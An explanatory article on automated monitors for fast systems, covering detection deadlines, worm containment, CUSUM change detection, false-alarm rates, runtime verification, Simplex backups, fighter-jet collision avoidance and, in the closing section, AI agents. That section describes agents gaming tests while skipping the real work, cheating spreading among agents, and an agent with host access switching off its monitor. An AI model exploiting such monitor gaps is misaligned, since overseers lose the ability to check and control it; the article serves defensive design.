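# Automated monitoring of fast-acting algorithms, and what happens when the monitor fails

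## How fast a monitor must be

A monitor is a program or a person that observes a running system and can raise an alarm or intervene. Companies use automated monitors for trading programs, cloud services and AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks through a series of actions with software tools), because these systems can fail faster than people can understand what has gone wrong.

To stop a malfunction, a monitor has to observe something unusual, a program or a person has to decide that the fault is real, and some mechanism has to act on the decision, such as by cutting the power, canceling the orders, or revoking an AI agent's access. All three steps must finish within the time to harm, which runs from the start of the malfunction to the first irreversible damage.

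observation time + decision time + action time < time to harm

The first two terms make up the detection delay. The left side should use worst-case values, and the right side the shortest plausible time, because a monitor that meets the deadline only on average will often miss it. Suppose a program reads a gauge once a second and raises an alarm after three bad readings in a row. If a fault begins just after a reading, the first bad reading comes almost a second later and the third almost three seconds later. If the shutdown takes two more seconds, the monitor protects only against harm that takes longer than five seconds to arrive. Reading the gauge more often would shorten the delay much more than faster decision code would.

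### The deadline in car safety

Car engineers have turned this inequality into a formal requirement. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, defines a "fault-tolerant time interval". According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), this is the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, and the car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) defines the fault handling time as the sum of a detection interval and a reaction interval, at the end of which the car has reached a safe state. This sum must be less than the fault-tolerant time interval.

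A teaching example in *FTTI* (2024), a post on a functional-safety blog, allows 500 milliseconds for unintended acceleration. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres in that time. A surprised driver needs roughly a second or more to brake, so the driver cannot respond within that limit.

How much time a monitor has left to react depends on its design. A safety manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments distinguishes hardware checks that are always on from checks that the application software runs periodically, and it counts the maximum time a check takes to find a fault as the detection interval. A memory test that runs every 200 milliseconds therefore uses two fifths of a 500-millisecond limit before anything reacts. Distance between parts also adds delay. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* points out that when many components contribute to one function,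 their latencies add up, which is an argument for moving the function onto one central computer. That computer then becomes a single point of failure, however.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the deadline, is the less certain number. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says the standard tells engineers to divide up the interval but gives very little guidance on how. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* adds that engineers can record the moment of a fault definitively but still judge the onset of the hazard subjectively. So even in a mature field with a written standard, the deadline is partly an expert's estimate. It is unlikely to be more certain for a program that trades shares or edits a company's files, because what counts as "damage that nobody can undo" depends on who was on the other side of the trade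 or whether a backup exists.

Sometimes a monitor's deadline is zero. In a worked example in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015), any erroneous current through an actuator is treated as immediately dangerous, so the fault-tolerant time is 0 seconds. An after-the-fact monitor, which checks actions once they have taken effect, cannot meet that deadline at any speed. The system needs either a design that prevents the erroneous current or a blocking monitor that must approve any current before it flows. An AI agent about to delete the only copy of a database poses the same problem.

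Stopping is also not always safe. A self-driving car at speed cannot just switch off, so it needs a backup channel, and *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires every step of the switch-over to finish within the interval. The robot controller in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) handles this with two computing nodes. It detected a hung processor in about 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. Rebooting the faulty node took around 40 seconds, longer than almost any deadline would allow, but the reboot did not count against the deadline because the other node kept running.

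*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the intervals of ISO 26262, the car standard, to networks of connected devices, where automated reactions must succeed before the fault-tolerant interval ends. In a network, however, one faulty device can make others faulty, which the standard's inequality does not account for.

### Failures that spread

Suppose each faulty component passes its fault to k others per hour, and a monitor isolates each faulty component after a mean delay of D hours. Each faulty component then produces an average of kD new ones before it is isolated, so successive generations have average sizes of 1, kD, (kD)² and so on. If kD is below 1, the generations shrink on average, and the average total is 1/(1 − kD) components. If kD is above 1, the generations grow on average, and the failure spreads until healthy components run short, unless it happens to die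 out early. If kD is exactly 1, the average total is infinite in this model. The monitor can therefore contain failures reliably only if kD is below 1.

With k at 2 per hour, a delay of 20 minutes gives kD = 2/3, and one initial fault leads to 3 faulty components, including the first. At 29 minutes, kD is 0.967 and the expected total is 30. At 30 minutes, kD is 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite total. At 40 minutes, each generation is a third larger than the last. A modest slowdown can therefore make a monitor that was comfortably fast enough useless, and there may be little sign of trouble until the delay reaches 30 minutes.

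In July 2001 the internet worm Code-Red, a program that copied itself from one web server to the next, infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In 2003 Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated how quickly a defence would have had to react. Each infected machine in their model tries 10 random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belong to vulnerable machines. Each infected machine therefore infects 0.00084 others a second, or one every 20 minutes, so kD < 1 requires isolating each machine in under 20 minutes. The simulation gave the same limit. Blacklisting the addresses of infected machines within 20 minutes held the worm to 1% of the vulnerable population after a day, with 95% certainty. With any longer delay the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine, and with a delay of two hours it did so within the day.

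Blacklisting has to catch each infected machine separately. Moore and colleagues also simulated a filter that recognises the worm's content, so that one signature, once distributed, blocks every copy. With such a filter the delay runs only once, from the first infection, and what matters is how large the failure has become when the filter switches on. If a failure doubles every 10 minutes, a 60-minute delay allows six doublings, which multiplies the initial damage by 2⁶ = 64. Sending the alarm ten minutes sooner halves the damage. Code-Red at its early pace doubled about every 14 minutes, which turns one infected machine into roughly 400 in two hours. That is about 0.1% of the vulnerable machines, which fits the simulated result that the content filter could take up to two hours, six times as long as blacklisting, and still contain the worm.

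More aggressive worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, ten times Code-Red's rate, the blacklist had to take effect within 3 minutes to keep infections to 10%, and the content filter within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, even the content filter had only about 2 minutes. During the real outbreak, people took sixteen days to remove the underlying weakness from most machines. Moore and colleagues concluded that a defence would have to react automatically, within minutes.

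Two of their other findings matter for anyone who designs to the kD condition. First, the average outcome understates the risk. After four hours without containment, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but a worm that found a few targets early by chance spread much further, and a designer who wanted 95% confidence had to plan for 80%. Second, a fast reaction does not make up for gaps in coverage. Even when the 100 best-connected internet providers ran the filter, covering 99.7% of the routes between networks, no reaction time could keep infections below 18% against a worm making 100 attempts a second. An infected machine on an unwatched route has no D in the formula, because nothing ever isolates it.

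These results come from simulations that assume idealised, random spread and from the internet of more than twenty years ago. The same arithmetic applies to anything that one component passes to another, such as a corrupt configuration file or, in experiments with groups of AI agents, the habit of cheating. Usually k is harder to determine than D, because an engineer can measure D in a drill but can learn k for a new kind of failure only after it has started to spread.

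### Speed against false alarms

Designers make a monitor wait after the first odd reading before it raises the alarm, because healthy systems also produce odd readings. The robot controller in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* took 52 milliseconds to report a lost heartbeat signal and over 2 seconds to report a faulty sensor. Nearly all of that delay came from waiting times of 50 and 2,000 milliseconds, which its designers had set to filter out passing noise. Statisticians have a fairly exact answer to how long a monitor has to wait.

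In quickest change detection, a stream of measurements follows one probability distribution while the system is healthy and switches to another at an unknown moment. The monitor should detect the switch as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms. The oldest method, the control chart that Walter Shewhart developed for factories, compares each new measurement with fixed limits and ignores earlier ones. It works for large, sudden faults but reacts slowly to small ones. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that adds up the evidence from successive measurements, now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum".

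Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, set out the procedure. Call the probability density of a measurement x in a healthy system f₀(x) and its density in a faulty system f₁(x). The monitor keeps a running score W that starts at 0, and after each measurement it computes

new W = max(0, old W + ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)])

and raises the alarm as soon as W reaches a threshold h. The logarithm is positive when the measurement looks more like a fault than like normal running, and negative otherwise. Suppose healthy readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the fault moves their average up to 1. The logarithm then simplifies to x − 0.5. A reading of 1.8 adds 1.3 to the score, and a reading of 0.2 takes 0.3 away. In a healthy system the score loses half a point per reading on average, and because it cannot drop below zero it hovers near the bottom. After the fault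 it gains half a point per reading on average and climbs towards h.

As the threshold h rises, the delay in detecting a fault grows in proportion to h, while the protection against false alarms grows exponentially. For the score to reach h in a healthy system, some run of readings must look e^h times more probable under the fault than under normal running. The chance that a run starting at any given reading ever gets that far is at most 1 in e^h, so the mean time between false alarms is at least e^h readings. The delay after a real fault is about h divided by the information per sample, which is the average amount that one faulty reading adds to the score (technically the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats).

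No other test can do substantially better than CUSUM. Gary Lorden gave the first proof of this kind in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). He judged a test by its worst case, in which the fault starts at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful sequence of earlier readings. He showed that CUSUM approaches the shortest possible delay by that measure as false alarms become rarer, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal. Moustakides also found an interpretation of Lorden's worst case that is relevant to monitoring a capable adversary. As Veeravalli and Banerjee describe it, the criterion corresponds to an opponent who sees the same readings as the monitor and uses them to choose when the change happens. The opponent chooses only the timing, and the theory takes the form of the fault as given.

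For the shift of one standard deviation, the information per sample is 0.5. If the operator accepts one false alarm per million samples, h is the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, and the delay is about 13.8/0.5, or 28 samples. The table gives the same calculation for subtler faults and for a false-alarm limit a thousand times stricter.

| Size of the shift (standard deviations) | Information per sample | Delay at one false alarm per million samples | Delay at one false alarm per billion samples |
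|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 samples | 41 samples |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 111 samples | 166 samples |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,760 samples | 4,140 samples |

Cutting false alarms a thousandfold makes a monitor take half again as long to detect a fault, whereas a fault one tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to detect. A monitoring team that wants faster alarms should therefore look for a measurement that separates healthy from faulty behavior more clearly before it debates thresholds.

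The right-hand column also shows what happens when the watched system speeds up. Say the first monitor takes one sample a second, so that a false alarm comes about every twelve days and detection takes 28 seconds. If the system and the sampling both run 1,000 times faster, and the operator still tolerates only one false alarm in twelve days, that period now holds a billion samples. The threshold rises to 20.7 and the delay to about 41 samples, but each sample lasts a millisecond, so detection takes 41 milliseconds. That is about 670 times faster than before, so detection nearly keeps pace with the system.

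People do not react faster when the system runs faster. If the slow version does irreversible harm after ten minutes, detection leaves 572 seconds in which an engineer can look at a graph, phone a colleague and pull the kill switch, a control that stops the system at once. In the fast version, the harm comes after 0.6 seconds and detection leaves 559 milliseconds, which is plenty of time for a program to respond but too little for a person to read the alert. If an engineer takes five minutes to respond, the fast system does as much in that time as the slow one does in three and a half days. In many fast systems, then, the main delay comes from deciding and acting rather than from statistical detection.

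A hard deadline also suggests fixing the permissible delay and minimising false alarms. Mei (2006) considered this approach in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, whereas most of the literature fixes the false alarm rate and minimises the delay. In the example with 0.5 nats per sample, a deadline of 20 samples allows a threshold of 10, which guarantees an average of at least 22,000 samples between false alarms. A deadline of 10 samples lowers the threshold to 5 and the guarantee to about 150 samples. If the deadline is tight enough, the operator has to accept frequent false alarms, find better measurements, or slow the system down.

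This analysis assumes that the samples are independent and that the fault's effect on them is known in advance. The example sped up the system along with the sampling to keep the samples independent. Reading a slow thermometer a thousand times a second gives a thousand nearly identical readings, which together provide little more information than one. Veeravalli and Banerjee report Tze Leung Lai's result that the delay formula still holds for dependent samples in the limit of rare false alarms, provided it uses the long-run information per sample, which can be much smaller than the figure for independent samples.

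When the fault is unknown, the monitor can calculate which fault in a family of possible faults would best explain the recent data and use that one in the score. In the limit, the delay is as short as it would be if the fault were known in advance, but this is guaranteed only if the real fault belongs to the family. The method also takes more computation, because the simple update rule no longer works and the program has to go back over past data, or at least over a carefully sized recent window of it.

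*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) shows how much the assumptions can matter for an AI model. The monitor had to detect when a language model begins to make things up while writing an answer. It was tested on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained invented passages marked by human annotators. The monitor received 33 measurements for each token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. Itkin estimated that these carried 3.5 nats of information per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens.

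The actual monitors were about nine times slower. The quickest, a neural network whose output fed a CUSUM score, raised the alarm 11.5 tokens after the start of the invention and caught only 24% of the cases. If every miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the gap arose because the network's score contained only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats, which would have meant a delay of 5.9 tokens even with independent samples. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the shortness of the run. Scores of neighbouring tokens were too similar for the formula for independent samples to fit, and the usual correction for dependent samples predicted a delay of about 126 tokens, which was far too long. Neither adding a further measurement nor changing the training objective helped.

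The 1.3-token figure is rough because it depends on a simplified model of the measurements; another estimate gives 1.6. The practical result is discouraging either way, because an invented passage in these data lasted 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm tended to come at about the point where a typical passage ended. The limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens was also generous, since the texts ran to about 120 tokens and it therefore allowed roughly one false alarm in every clean text.

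The problem here is that most of the faults produce no alarm when they begin. Clock time is not an obstacle, since 11.5 tokens take less than a quarter of a second at fifty tokens a second. The claim that statistics is seldom the bottleneck holds up well for faults that stand out in the data, such as a dead sensor, a missing heartbeat or a trading program that sends a hundred times its normal volume of orders. The claim is much weaker for faults of meaning, where a faulty output looks almost exactly like a good one.

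### Rare faults and the meaning of an alarm

Even a fast, accurate monitor can produce alarms that are nearly all false if real faults are rare. The monitor that samples once a second and gives a false alarm about every twelve days produces about 32 false alarms a year. If the system fails once a year, about one alarm in 33 is real.

The effect is stronger for monitors that judge single actions. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 99% of bad actions and 1% of good ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good actions. So 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. Many people who hear "99% accurate" expect about 99 in 100 to be real. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, after the base rate, which here is the share of all actions that are bad.

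*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks, and argues that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. The numbers above support this. Catching all 100 bad actions instead of 99 would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but wrongly flagging 1 good action in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 would raise it to about half.

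The effect of this ratio depends on what happens after an alarm. If people review each one, they have a hundred cases to read for every real one, and overloaded staff start to skim. If the monitor halts the system by itself, 99 halts in 100 are needless, and somebody will eventually raise its threshold or switch it off. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for break-ins, where acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies to govern the response. But waiting uses part of the same time budget as every other step, and a fault that causes harm within half a second leaves very little time to wait.

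A second check on the flagged actions is often the faster remedy, since it delays only 1% of all actions. If another monitor with the same error rates examines only the 10,098 alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. The share of real alarms rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2. A copy of the first monitor would make the same mistakes on the same actions, so the share would not change.

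## How a simple monitor can guard a complex system

A monitor that had to analyze everything a complex system does would be about as complex as the system, and about as likely to contain mistakes. Engineers mainly avoid this by checking the system against a few written rules, keeping a simple backup ready to take over, or slowing the system down until an ordinary check can keep up. None of these methods requires the monitor to trace how the system reaches its decisions or assess whether they are good.

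### Checking written rules

In runtime verification, software translates a written rule into a small automaton, a program that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the system's events. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, contrasts this method with model checking, which examines every possible run of a system in advance. Model checking needs a precise description of the system, and the number of possible runs often becomes unmanageable. Runtime verification examines only the current run, so it also works on a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

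Engineers often write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A formula in this logic describes a run that never ends, but a monitor can check only the part that has happened so far. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. The monitor reports "violated" if no possible continuation could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every possible continuation would, and "not yet known" otherwise.

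Suppose a program that manages files produces the five events below, and three monitors each check one rule.

| Event | "Never delete" | "Eventually make a backup" | "There is always another backup to come" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 2. Write | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 3. Delete | violated | not yet known | not yet known |
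| 4. Read | violated | not yet known | not yet known |
| 5. Back up | violated | satisfied | not yet known |

The monitor for "never delete" reports the violation as soon as it happens, and no later event can change that verdict. It can never report "satisfied", because a deletion could always still follow. The monitor for "eventually make a backup" reports "satisfied" at event 5, when the backup is made. If no backup ever came, it would report "not yet known" forever, because the next event could always be the backup. The monitor for the rule in the last column never reaches a verdict, because no finite log can show whether backups will continue.

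A monitor can reach either verdict on some rules. The monitor for "no deletion before the first backup" needs only three states. It starts in a waiting state, moves to "violated" if it reads a deletion or to "satisfied" if it reads a backup, and can then stop. Bauer and colleagues use a rule of the same form to catch programs that start parallel tasks before finishing their own setup.

Their software automatically builds one such automaton for the runs that obey the rule and another for the runs that break it. In each, it marks the states from which the run can still continue in a way that fits that automaton. Both automata read the same events. Once the first has no marked state left, the rule can no longer be obeyed and the verdict is "violated". Once the second has none left, the rule can no longer be broken and the verdict is "satisfied". The verdict comes with the first event that settles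 the question, so no correct monitor could reach it sooner.

In theory, the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, but in practice it is seldom very large. Bauer and colleagues tried their method on 97 rules from a public collection of real software specifications, and nearly all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

The same test also showed that 43 of the 97 rules, though reasonable-looking, were useless to a monitor, because their automaton had a single state that always gave "not yet known". "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a rule of this kind. A monitor can't tell from a log that the rule has been broken, because the answer may still come, or that it will always hold, because another request may follow. Adding a deadline fixes this. If the rule is "every request gets an answer within five seconds", a monitor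 can tell exactly when a system has broken it. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and one that is too short produces false alarms.

Even a "monitorable" rule can be violated without the monitor detecting it. Bauer and colleagues adopt a definition from the computer scientists Pnueli and Zaks, under which a rule is monitorable if a verdict always remains possible, whatever has happened so far. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives the example "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". This rule is monitorable because a failure at any moment would violate it. But a system that runs forever with neither a failure nor a success also violates the rule, and the monitor never reports it. Stricter definitions exclude such rules. A designer who wants a guarantee that every violation will be caught should use rules for which every violation shows up after a finite number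 of events.

The monitor also has to observe the relevant events. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, covers monitors that observe only part of a system and give a verdict only when their observations justify one. If the log in the example records direct deletions but not deletions by scripts, the verdict on "never delete" can stay at "not yet known" long after a script has deleted the files. Most of the effort in runtime verification therefore goes into writing the right rules and recording the right events, and very little into running the automaton.

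If nobody can undo a deletion, the automaton has to act as a blocking monitor and prevent any event that would lead to "violated". This works well enough for files but not for a moving car, because by the time the next metre of road would bring a collision, the car can no longer stop before it.

### Keeping a backup ready

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is too late to brake. A monitor therefore has to check whether a backup could still prevent the harm, and hand control to the backup before it is too late. Engineers call this runtime assurance. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller that is not fully verified runs the system, a simple verified controller stands by, and a switching rule determines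 which one is in control.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later paper of his, illustrates it with a program that sorts lists. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while a faster and more complicated program may contain errors. The fast program runs first, under a time limit, and can only rearrange the items, so it cannot add, change or lose any. A short check then scans its output once to see whether it is in order. If the output is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting in the fast program's place.

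A command to an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is right. Sha proposes accepting any command that leaves the aircraft in a state from which the simple controller could still recover, and rejecting the rest. The Boeing 777 applies this idea. Its normal controller is new and complicated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

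A vehicle driving towards a stationary obstacle shows how to calculate the switching point. The backup controller can do only one thing, which is to brake. At speed v, with deceleration a, it must take over no later than at the distance

v²/(2a) + v × latency

where the latency is the time that the monitor and the brakes take to respond. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) and a deceleration of 6 m/s², braking takes 900/12 = 75 metres. A latency of half a second adds 15 metres. The untrusted controller may drive as it likes until the obstacle is 90 metres away.

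Those 90 metres are enough only if the untrusted controller doesn't speed the vehicle up during the half-second before the brakes respond. If the vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² in that time, it reaches 31.5 metres per second and needs 98 metres to stop. The designer has to allow for the worst the untrusted controller could do in that half-second. Wrong assumptions about the road matter more. If the surface is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², a vehicle that switches at 90 metres hits the obstacle at about 76 kilometres an hour. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system departs far enough from the model.

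The formula doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller makes its decisions. Hobbs and colleagues regard this as the main attraction of runtime assurance, because verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they replace the controller. They add that a designer still needs some confidence in the controller, and that runtime assurance doesn't suit every system.

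The main drawback of a simple monitor is that it can interrupt safe behaviour. Drivers at 108 kilometres an hour routinely follow the car ahead at 60 metres, which is safe because that car is moving too. A backup that treated it as a stationary obstacle would take over constantly. Engineers can reduce these unnecessary takeovers with a better model, but a better model is harder to verify. They can calculate the safe region in advance, which makes the check quick but often makes the region smaller than it needs to be. Alternatively, they can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every moment, which copes better with changing surroundings but becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks. With either method, the manoeuvre has to end in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a car at a stop, an aeroplane circling or a spacecraft in a stable orbit.

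Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several backup controllers and work out the safe region for its current situation, to let the untrusted controller do more before a backup takes over. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving. They note that safety filters, a related design that adjusts commands instead of switching controllers, can make the commands oscillate rapidly.

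### Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 went into a dive. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him to recover three times over the radio but could do nothing else. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

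The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to *Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force article by Shapiro, the system prompts the pilot to act when a crash is imminent. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, climbs at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control. The pilot is the untrusted controller in this case, and the backup can perform only one manoeuvre.

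The designers ranked three requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low and fast towards the ground on purpose, and they can override the system. If it kept interrupting them, they would stop using it. The system avoids most false alarms by waiting until the last moment to act, because a pilot who means to pull up has nearly always done so by then. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) argues that a complete design must meet the requirements for no harm and no nuisance together, and finds that the published alternatives do not.

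Shapiro reports that in tests ending in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If each recovery counts as an independent trial, this rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. That is a good result, but testing alone could never establish the rate that civil aviation requires for its worst failures, which Hobbs and colleagues give as one in a billion flight hours. The rest of the evidence has to come from analysis, which is feasible because the system does so little.

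Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with the US Air Force and NASA, and its page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same numbers as minimums when she announced a sale to Israel in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s. For comparison, the US Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 lives between 1992 and 2004 in the type of crash the system is meant to prevent, according to the military news site DefenceTalk.

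These are among the strongest results for any automatic monitor, because each save is a specific event in which the system turned away an aircraft that was heading for the ground. But the totals come from the maker and the air force, and they leave out needless interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of such fatalities, but this is weaker evidence than the saves, and it comes from the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system.

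Shapiro writes that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) was fully functional in the early 1990s, when an analysis of accident data halted the programme. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot was incapacitated or reacted too late. The system has since spread to the F-35, and the US Navy is to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tests a related safety filter on an experimental F-16 and points out that the same arrangement can supervise complex flight software as well as pilots.

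### Slowing the system down

If a monitor is too slow for the system it watches, designers can also slow the system down. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so being a few microseconds faster than a rival can be worth a lot of money. The US exchange IEX uses a "speed bump" that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives its computers time to update prices before faster traders can exploit the old ones.

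After the first 350 microseconds, a constant delay doesn't reduce the number of orders per second that arrive from a malfunctioning program. The delay helps a monitor only if a computer inspects each order while it waits, and 350 microseconds is enough time for a few simple checks. The drawback is that every harmless order waits too.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a more radical change. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then auction them at a single price. Arriving first within an interval would no longer matter. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that the design of continuous markets implicitly relies on infinitely fast computers, while batch auctions work within computers' real limits. They also expected batches to make very brief price crashes less likely, because more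 orders would stand ready at each price. They based this prediction on their analysis rather than on results from an exchange that had made the change.

With auctions every tenth of a second, a program has up to 100 milliseconds to examine a whole batch, and can cancel a faulty trader's orders before the next auction. A person is too slow to do this. Giving an engineer five minutes to check each batch would require auctions five minutes apart, which few investors would accept. Even auctions every tenth of a second make an order wait 50 milliseconds on average. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises the case for high-speed trading, whose defenders say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. They would therefore count any slowing as a loss. The most extreme way to slow a market is a market-wide halt, which stops all trading after a steep fall in prices.

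Rate limits cap the number of actions in a given time, which limits the damage a program can do before anyone responds. If a program may delete at most ten files a minute and an engineer needs five minutes to stop it, it can delete no more than 50. Rate limits also slow failures that spread. Limiting the Code-Red worm to one connection attempt a second instead of ten would have given defenders more than three hours, rather than 20 minutes, to isolate each infected machine. However, legitimate bursts of activity have to wait too. Rate limits also count actions regardless of their importance, so they don't prevent a single action from doing all the damage. And a limit on each program gives little protection if a thousand programs run at once.

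In a staged release, a company sends new software to a small share of machines, waits for signs of trouble, and only then sends it to the rest. The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step for the faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. A larger first stage is more likely to reveal a fault. If an update crashes one machine in 1,000, a first stage of 1,000 machines has only a 63% chance of producing a crash, and it takes about 3,000 machines to raise the chance to 95%. The company also has to wait longer than a fault takes to detect, and a fault that appears only on a certain date will go unnoticed in every stage that ends before then. When the update repairs a security flaw, the machines still waiting for it stay open to attack.

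### What carries over to AI agents

These designs work where someone can state the harm in advance, where the system can reach a safe state, or where the work can wait. Recent research on learned controllers relies mostly on the first two conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines that contain learned components, because testing before release cannot anticipate everything they will do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning in two use cases and notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each.

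That is manageable for a robot with one job but harder for an AI agent. An agent may answer emails in the morning and reorganise a database in the afternoon. Some harms are the same in both tasks and easy to write down, such as deleting backups, spending more than a set amount or sending passwords to an outside address. A small automaton in front of the agent's tools can be an excellent monitor for these harms, provided the agent has no other route to the same result.

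Other harms are hard to express as a rule that a simple monitor can check. "Never mislead the customer" and "never introduce a subtle error into the accounts" contain no event that an automaton could recognise. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) deals with this problem for AI agents that propose changes to cloud infrastructure. A gate holds each proposed change until it has passed an approval procedure. The gate can enforce that procedure strictly, but the assurance that the change is not a mistake "remains probabilistic and calibration-dependent".

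A simple monitor can guard a system of any complexity if its check covers everything users want from the system, but the protection weakens as the gap between the check and the real goal grows. In Sha's sorting program, the check on the sorted list covers everything anyone wants from sorting, so a cleverer sorter cannot do any harm that the check would miss. Software tests cover only part of what users want. An agent that is good at passing tests may find ways to pass them without doing the rest, and more capable agents are likely to find more such ways, so this gap matters more as AI models improve.

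A monitor also needs reliable information about the world. The 90-metre rule is useless if the car's cameras miss the obstacle, and in many modern vehicles a learned component interprets the camera images. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the design to perception as well as control. It warns that ordinary redundancy can still fail when learned components share the same faults, and favours combining different kinds of algorithms or sensors. *GURU* (2026) cites similar experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry is faults shared by every identical copy of the software.

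The backup is another difficulty, because no simple, verified program can take over halfway through a contract negotiation and finish it properly. *GURU* has a trusted layer for engineering and operations work because validated tools, such as equation solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms, already exist for that work. A rules engine chooses between these tools and the AI agents. For most office work the only backup is to stop and undo. That works well if the agent works on a copy of the files and somebody keeps the original, but it works poorly if the agent has moved half of a live database, and it can't reverse an email that has already been sent.

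Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part. On an aircraft, separate hardware or strict software partitions can ensure this. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on the machine that hosts its monitor violates this requirement, because it could switch the monitor off, deliberately or by accident. The monitor should therefore run on a different machine, with access rights that the agent doesn't have.

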